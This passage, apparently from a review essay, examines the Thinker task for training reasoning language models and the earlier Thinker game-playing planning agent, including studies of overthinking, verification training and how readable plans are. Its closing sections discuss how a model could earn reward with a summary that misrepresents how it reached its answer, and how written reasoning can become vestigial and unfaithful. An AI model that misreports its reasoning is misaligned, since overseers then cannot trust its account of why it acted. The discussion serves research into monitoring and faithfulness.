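Earlier studies of overthinking found the same behavior in reasoning models trained in the usual way. Giving the check its own stage, with a separate reward, evidently doesn't teach the model when to stop.

The value of extra stages depends partly on the token budget. In *Thinking Costs Tokens*, Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) compared a single answer from GPT-5.4 mini with a system that plans, drafts answers, checks them and, given enough tokens, repairs them. They tested both on 1,000 questions about financial reports at 14 token budgets, counting each input token as about a sixth of an output token to reflect its lower price. With 1,000 tokens, the single answer was right 18% of the time and the staged system almost never, because planning used up the budget. With 1,500 tokens, the staged system was right 24% of the time and the single answer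 20.6%. With 42,000, the largest budget, the figures were about 44% and 40%.

The threshold doesn't carry over to the Thinker task. Nolasque and colleagues did no training, and their checker is a program that tests arithmetic and citations, which is more dependable than a small model's evaluation of its own work. They also capped the single answer at 256 output tokens, so a larger budget gave it more source material but no more tokens for reasoning. That makes the staged system's lead at high budgets less impressive.

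Chen and colleagues provide better evidence that Verification training has value of its own. They trained three Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, either to answer questions or only to judge whether their own answers were right. At test time, every model answered the question without a separate checking stage. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 20.2% after training on answers and 21.7% after training on judgments, and its responses were about a quarter shorter. Alternating between the two kinds of training raised the average to 22.7%.

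Extra tokens at test time can't explain the result for judgment training, because the better model wrote less. Training on answers raised the small model's accuracy at judging solutions from R7B only from 45.6% to 46.0%, while training on judgments raised it to 62.3%. This supports Chung and colleagues' decision to reward verification directly.

The benefits are modest, though, and less consistent in larger models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, alternating training raised the average from 38.9% to 40.3%. Training only on judgments gave 38.4% and lowered the AIME 2025 score from 18.1% to 11.7%, but it also cut the average response from 4,458 tokens to 1,152. Mixing both objectives within each training step did worse than alternating between them at all three model sizes, which gives some support for keeping the two kinds of learning separate.

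Other changes to training improve accuracy while shortening responses. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* describes SAGE-RL, which adds two concise responses to six ordinary ones in each training group. It raised R7B's score on MATH500 from 91.6% to 93% and cut the average response from 3,871 tokens to 2,141. The Thinker task raised the same model's score from a baseline of 91.0% to 92.8%. A fair comparison of such methods would plot accuracy against the number of tokens each model actually writes, since token limits alone are a poor guide to how much computation an answer takes.

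## From planning in games to readable reasoning

The Thinker task takes its name from a game-playing agent that Stephen Chung built with Ivan Anokhin and David Krueger. The agent, described in *Thinker: Learning to Plan and Act* (2023), can try out moves in a learned model of the game before making a real one. Chung and colleagues listed interpretability among its advantages, because a person can look at the agent's plan before it acts. The four stages in the 2025 paper also leave a record that a person can inspect, though the paper doesn't claim this advantage for language models.

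### Rehearsing moves in a learned model

Most planning programs search by rules that people wrote. MuZero, for example, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which has a formula for choosing the next line of play to explore and another for choosing the move. The 2023 Thinker agent has to learn both choices. It has a world model, a network that learns from real play to predict what a series of moves would lead to. Before each real move, the agent makes 19 imaginary ones:

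1. The world model starts from the current position in the real game.
2. The agent picks a move, and the model predicts the next position, the reward for the move, and the position's value, meaning the total reward still to come.
3. The agent either continues from the predicted position or returns to the starting one to try something else. At a depth of five moves it has to return, because predictions become less reliable further ahead.
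4. After the 19th imaginary move, the agent makes one move in the real game, and the process begins again from the new position.

A line of $n$ imaginary moves gets the score

$$g = \hat r_1 + \gamma \hat r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}\hat r_n + \gamma^n \hat v_n,$$

where each $\hat r$ is a predicted reward, $\hat v_n$ is the predicted value of the last position, and $\gamma$ is the discount rate. The main test was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one pushed into a corner is stuck there. With the Sokoban discount of 0.97 and some invented numbers, a line that earns 1 on its third move and ends in a position worth 2 scores about 2.77. A line that earns nothing and jams a box in a corner, leaving a position worth 0, scores 0.

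The agent receives the average and best scores for each possible first move, and how often it has tried that move. It gets the same figures for its current place in the search. The summary usually has fewer than 100 numbers. When Chung and colleagues removed these statistics and also gave the agent no memory, it failed to learn to plan.

After 50 million frames of Sokoban, the agent solved about 95% of levels. The same learning algorithm without the world model solved 56.7%. The next-best method, a network called DRC whose design suits this kind of puzzle, solved 93%. On 57 Atari games, the median score was 261% of a human reference score with the world model and 102% without it. Planning helped most in shooting games, where it is useful to predict fast-moving objects. It gave no advantage in Q*bert, because the player makes a real choice only once every five or more moves, so a five-move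 plan covers only one choice.

The fixed search uses a lot of computation, since every real move takes 20 steps. *Dynamic Thinker*, Kevin Wang's 2025 workshop paper on work with Chung and others, added an action that ends the search and a small penalty for each step. Wang tested the new agent on packing problems with nine items and a weight limit. With a penalty of 0.002 per step, it scored 0.933 after penalties and averaged three steps per move, while the best fixed-length agent scored 0.900 with nine steps. A penalty of 0.008 could make the agent search too little. In a version with a bonus for perfect packing, it scored 1.212 at that penalty, while the best fixed-length agent scored 1.600. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) addresses the same problem in settings that keep changing while the agent plans, using a policy that decides at each point whether to act immediately or plan. The Thinker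 task has no comparable penalty for tokens.

### What a visible plan reveals

The world model predicts whole game frames, so a person can watch the agent's imaginary moves. In one Sokoban example, the agent imagines four sequences of moves that push different boxes towards targets, then follows the third for its next five real moves. The frames also show that the agent tends to abandon a sequence once it reaches a position it can't undo, a habit that nobody programmed.

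The agent, however, receives only the summary numbers and the world model's internal state, not the frames. The part of the model that predicts values does take the frames as input, but Chung and colleagues designed it so that it could learn to ignore inaccurate ones. A person could therefore see a badly wrong picture of the future while the agent acted on a good estimate of that future's value.

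*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) tests how much an agent's plan helps predict its later behavior. It compares four agents trained on Sokoban. MuZero and the 2023 Thinker agent plan in a world model. DRC has no world model but behaves as if it plans, and IMPALA, a standard learning algorithm, doesn't plan. The researchers trained separate networks to predict each agent's next five moves, counting a prediction as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, accuracy was 40% when the network received only the current position and move, and 87% when it also received the plan. The Thinker agent's plans gave a similar improvement. The internal activations of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately.

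A second test was to predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue tile within five moves. Plans helped here too, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA did not, probably because the tile had no effect on the reward and those agents could ignore it. The plans showed the tile because Chung and colleagues had trained the world model to reproduce all features of the position. If they had trained it only on what mattered for the reward, the plans might have left out the tile.

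When the world model was accurate, the researchers could predict the behavior of DRC or IMPALA by simulating the agent inside it, and these predictions were better than those they made for the planning agents from their plans. They then made the world model worse, for instance by shrinking it or by making a quarter of the agent's moves fail at random. Predictions of moves from plans generally held up better than those from simulation, though the results for the blue tile were mixed.

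All the observers in this study were neural networks, trained on up to 50,000 examples. For the Thinker agent, the network received every imagined line, because an observer generally can't tell which one the agent will follow. The study shows that the plans contain useful information, but not that a person could extract it.

### Changing the task and keeping the algorithm

The May version of the 2025 paper calls the Thinker task a form of environment augmentation. In reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the learner's observations and rewards, and researchers usually take it as given while they improve the algorithm. In both projects, Chung and his co-authors changed the environment and used an existing algorithm. In 2023 they wrapped a game in a world model and trained the agent with IMPALA. In 2025 they added three stages to the task of answering a question and trained the model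 with PPO. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) also redesign the environment for reasoning in *The Markovian Thinker*. Their model continues its reasoning from a state of constant size instead of everything it has written so far, so computation grows linearly with the length of the reasoning rather than quadratically.

The 2023 Thinker agent learns which moves to imagine, when to restart its search and how to use the results. The 2025 model instead follows a fixed schedule of one answer, one check and at most one further attempt, although it can search freely within each response.

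The 2023 agent and the 2025 model also get feedback from different sources. When the 2023 agent imagines a move, a separate network trained on real games predicts the result, which may be unfavorable. When the 2025 model checks its answer, its only feedback is more text from the same network that wrote the answer. In use, the third prompt does state that the answer is wrong, but that statement is based only on the model's own check.

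The 2023 agent and the Thinker task take nearly opposite approaches to reward. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) defines thinking as actions that earn no reward directly and change nothing in the outside world, but lead to better-rewarded actions later. The 2023 agent's imaginary moves fit this definition, since only real moves earn rewards. Chung and colleagues tried adding a reward for finding good plans, but it sped up early learning only slightly, and they concluded that the game's own rewards were enough. The argument for the Thinker task is that rewarding the final answer is not enough, so the task also gives the check and the summary their own rewards.

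These positions can both be right. The 2023 agent has to spread credit over 20 steps and has a running summary of the results, while a language model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a score. But the earlier result is a reason not to assume that the Thinker task works because of its separate rewards.

### Counting signs of doubt

A model's written reasoning is legible if a person can follow it, and faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. The May version mentions neither property by name, and the NeurIPS abstract is about accuracy and efficiency. Chung's argument that inspecting plans could make AI safer comes from the 2024 study and concerns game-playing agents.

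The closest claim in the May version is that models trained on the Thinker task may reason more directly. To test this, Chung and colleagues listed words that DeepSeek R1 often uses when it reconsiders something, such as "wait", "however" and "alternatively". They counted these reflection patterns in R1.5B's responses throughout training. The Thinker-trained model tended to use fewer of them than the baseline. In Q1.5B, reflection patterns increased more often during training without Summarization than with it. Chung and colleagues suggest that the summaries may discourage excessive reflection. They plot the counts as curves but don't quantify either difference.

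Using "wait", "however" or "alternatively" less often does not necessarily mean that a model reflects less. A model can write "Let me check again" a dozen times without using any of those words, and the Thinker-trained model kept rechecking answers that it had already approved.

Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested what happens when a model can't use these words. They used R1.5B and R7B, the starting models in the Thinker experiments, without further training. Their list had about thirty words, from "wait" and "hmm" to ordinary ones such as "we" and "using". In one condition, the prompt told the model to avoid the words and write formally. In the other, the software set the probability of completing a listed word to zero.

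Blocking the words raised R7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, from 38.7% to 41.5%, but lowered R1.5B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.1% to 10.1%. Blocking randomly chosen words instead gave lower scores in both cases, so some of the loss on AIME may come from blocking any words. The models could still check and revise their work without the usual words, which matters more for the Thinker results. Yu and colleagues conclude that the words tend to be surface cues and are not a reliable measure of reflection. A drop in the count could therefore reflect a change of style.

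It isn't clear that readers should want fewer of them. In the swimming pool example, R1.5B wrote "Not sure" beside the one assumption that made its first answer wrong. Without those words, the text would have been smoother but the mistake harder to find.

### A wrong argument in plain view

Chung and colleagues also print a failure, which is better evidence of what a reader can get from the stages. The problem concerns a sequence that begins 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, where each term is the sum of the two before it. With $r_k$ standing for the ratio $a_{k+1}/a_k$, it asks for the value of

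$$\lfloor r_1 \rfloor \times \{r_2\} \times \{r_3\} \times \dots \times \{r_{98}\} \times \lfloor a_{98}/2 \rfloor,$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number and the curly brackets mean keeping only the fractional part. The options are 2, 0, 1 and ½.

The fractional part of $r_k$ is $a_{k-1}/a_k$, because $a_{k+1} = a_k + a_{k-1}$. Multiplying the 97 fractional parts cancels nearly everything and leaves $1/a_{98}$. The first factor is 2 and the last is $a_{98}/2$, since $a_{98}$ is even, so the answer is 1.

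In Fast Thinking, R1.5B worked out the first few factors, wrote that the answer was probably 0 or 1, and then chose ½. In Verification, it rightly rejected ½, but it argued that a product of so many numbers below 1 must be close to zero. It also put the last factor at about 17, when the true value is about $10^{20}$. In Slow Thinking, it corrected that factor, and this removed the reason for expecting a tiny product. It then approximated each fractional part as 0.618 and wrote the whole expression as

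$$2 \times 0.618^{96} \times \frac{a_{98}}{2}.$$

It never worked this out. Instead, it repeated the argument that many numbers below 1 multiply to almost nothing, and answered 0.

A reader can reject that answer without solving the problem, because the product of nonzero factors can't be zero. Evaluating the model's own expression with a calculator gives about 1.9. The model counted 96 fractional parts instead of 97, and correcting the count gives about 1.2, which points to the correct option.

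The stages make the mistake easier to locate. In Fast Thinking, the model mentioned 0 only as a guess. Its argument for 0 first appeared in Verification, so the reader can look for the mistake there. A single long response might contain the same sentences, but the reader would have to work out where one attempt ended and the next began.

The example also shows a weakness in the rewards. The reward for this check depends only on its verdict, so training would have reinforced the argument about tiny products along with the correct "No".

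Chung and colleagues describe the failure as anchoring, in which Slow Thinking sticks to a flawed premise from Verification. That is plausible, but a single run can't establish it, because the model might have accepted the same argument without seeing it in Verification. The division into stages makes this easy to test: a researcher could delete the argument from Verification, generate the second attempt a hundred times, and count how often the answer was still 0. The May experiment with first answers from earlier checkpoints was a broader test of this kind, and its results suggest that the later stages do respond to the content of the first.

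Mathematical reasoning is easier for a reader to check because an answer is either right or wrong. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) points out that many positive reports about models' reflection come from tasks with a single correct answer. Open-ended tasks have many more plausible but wrong outputs, and a reader would find it harder to spot where a staged argument went wrong.

### Reasoning that a reader can't see

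The summary is the easiest stage to read and the least informative about how the model found its answer. The model writes it after a prompt stating that the answer is correct, and the reward doesn't require its steps to match those in Slow Thinking. A model that reached the right answer by luck could get the full reward for correctness by writing a textbook solution. Users don't see these summaries, because the stage runs only in training. Someone could add the prompt back after training, but it would state that the answer was correct when nobody had checked.

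The other stages can be misleading too. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a forum post, describes how training might leave behind written reasoning that a model no longer needs. At first, the model has to write out its steps to get the right answer. Later, it may learn to find the answer internally, without relying on the written steps. The steps then stop affecting the reward, so training neither favours nor removes them. They may survive only because they were common when training ended.

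Parts of the Thinker task could encourage this. Verification has no penalty for length, so a model that recognizes a wrong answer at once can still write pages of checks. Summaries under 300 tokens earn no reward, so the model has to write at least that much whether or not it needs the steps. Fast Thinking encourages it less, because unnecessary text uses up part of a 1,000-token limit. But a short derivation can also justify an answer that the model reached some other way.

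Staged text is still useful to a reader who treats it as an argument to check rather than a transcript of the model's thinking. The argument that the sequence product must be zero is wrong whether or not it caused the answer. The distinction matters more for safety, because predicting what a model will do next requires knowing the real reasons for its behavior. The 2024 study tested how well game-playing agents' plans predicted their moves. A similar test for the Thinker task would show people the Fast Thinking answer and the check, then ask them to predict the second answer. Comparing their predictions with those of people who saw only the first answer would show how much the check helps people predict the second answer.
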